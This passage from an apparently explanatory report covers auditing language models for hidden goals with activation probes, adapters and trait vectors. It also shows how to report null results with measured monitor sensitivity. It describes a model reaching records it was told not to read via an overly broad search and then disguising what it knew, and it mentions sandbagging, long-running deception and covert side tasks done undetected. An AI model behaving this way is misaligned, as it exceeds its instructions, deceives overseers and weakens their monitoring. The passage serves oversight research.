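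Another experiment is more relevant to goals that emerge during a developer's main training. When Shenoy and colleagues added a hidden behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it 22–26% of the time. When the behaviour was already in the model they used to build the adapter's training set, the rate fell to 8–10%. An auditor may have no earlier model that is free of the goal, and would then face the second case.

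Very simple adapters worked fairly well. In Qwen3-14B, adding one constant vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the information was already accessible and needed only light elicitation. If an adapter reveals a goal that the trait vectors missed, the auditor has good reason to doubt that concealment erased the information, although concealment may have weakened the signal along a trait direction.

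### Null findings in system cards

Developers have to describe results like these when they release a model. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic reports using several methods that read activations, but mostly not to detect hidden goals by monitoring traits. For Claude Opus 4.6, it lists activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence an output. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used persona vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" to study the causes of destructive actions.

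The Mythos Preview card also describes an earlier version of the model that was told not to read certain database records, but wrote a search so broad that it returned the answer to its task. Anthropic found no concerning features active while the model wrote the search, and took this null result as a sign that the broad search was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features related to cheating became strongly active, and features related to avoiding suspicion were active when the model disguised what it knew.

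This null result is better supported than most because the features became active later in the same transcript, which serves as a positive control. That activity shows the features could respond to this model's cheating in this task. It doesn't show that they would have responded to a plan to make the search too broad, because such a plan might involve different features from exploiting an answer already on the screen.

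Anthropic also discloses a weak vector in the same card. The researchers built a direction for evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested, from contrasting prompts, much as one builds a trait vector. They describe the resulting probe as "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with a second method that turns activations into text. As a control, they used the second method to examine about 2,700 turns from ordinary internal use and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in seven. These details help a reader judge how much weight to give a low reading.

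Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring "did not find any instances of" several serious behaviours, including deliberate underperformance on tests and long-running deception. This wording is suitably limited to what the monitoring found. To derive an upper limit on how often these behaviours occur, a reader would need to know what share of cases the monitoring catches. If a monitor that would catch every case finds nothing in a million conversations, the true rate is probably below 3 in a million. If it would catch only 30% of cases, the limit rises to 10 in a million.

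Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The company raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that some verdicts in an otherwise thorough card are more confident than the methods warrant. One concern is that the evaluators came mostly from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. Adding more evaluators from that family wouldn't solve this problem of overlapping failures.

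### Wording for a null result

A report of a null result should state the traits, the contexts, the controls, the measured sensitivity and the explanations that the auditor couldn't exclude. Here is a possible wording, with invented numbers:

> We measured eight traits (evil, sycophancy, hallucination, dishonesty, manipulativeness, overconfidence, machiavellianism and impoliteness) on 2,500 English prompts, 50 in each of 50 domains, and compared the model with an earlier checkpoint fine-tuned on harmless data by the same method. We did not test other languages or long agentic tasks. No trait reading crossed our alarm threshold, and the data rule out a shift larger than 1.5 standard deviations for any trait, averaged over any one domain. When we planted a mild trait-encouraging instruction in a single domain, the monitor flagged it in 17 of 20 runs. The monitor also flagged 9 of 30 hidden-objective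 models that we built from the same base model (30%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 49%) and 2 of 40 harmless ones (5%). If the hidden-objective models are representative, the null result lowers the probability of a hidden goal from our prior of 10% to about 7.6%, or between 5.6% and 9.1% over that interval. We had no checkpoint from before any concealment training, so we could not test for suppression. We do not claim that the model has no hidden goal, because one could still exist as a learned policy, as knowledge, or along directions we did not measure.

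"We found no evidence of hidden goals" is not enough to report, because it would also be true if the monitor had been switched off. An auditor who hasn't measured the monitor's sensitivity should say so and leave out the final probability that the model has a hidden goal. With a 10% prior and a 5% false alarm rate, that probability could be anywhere from zero, if the monitor catches every hidden goal, to about 10.5%, if it catches none.
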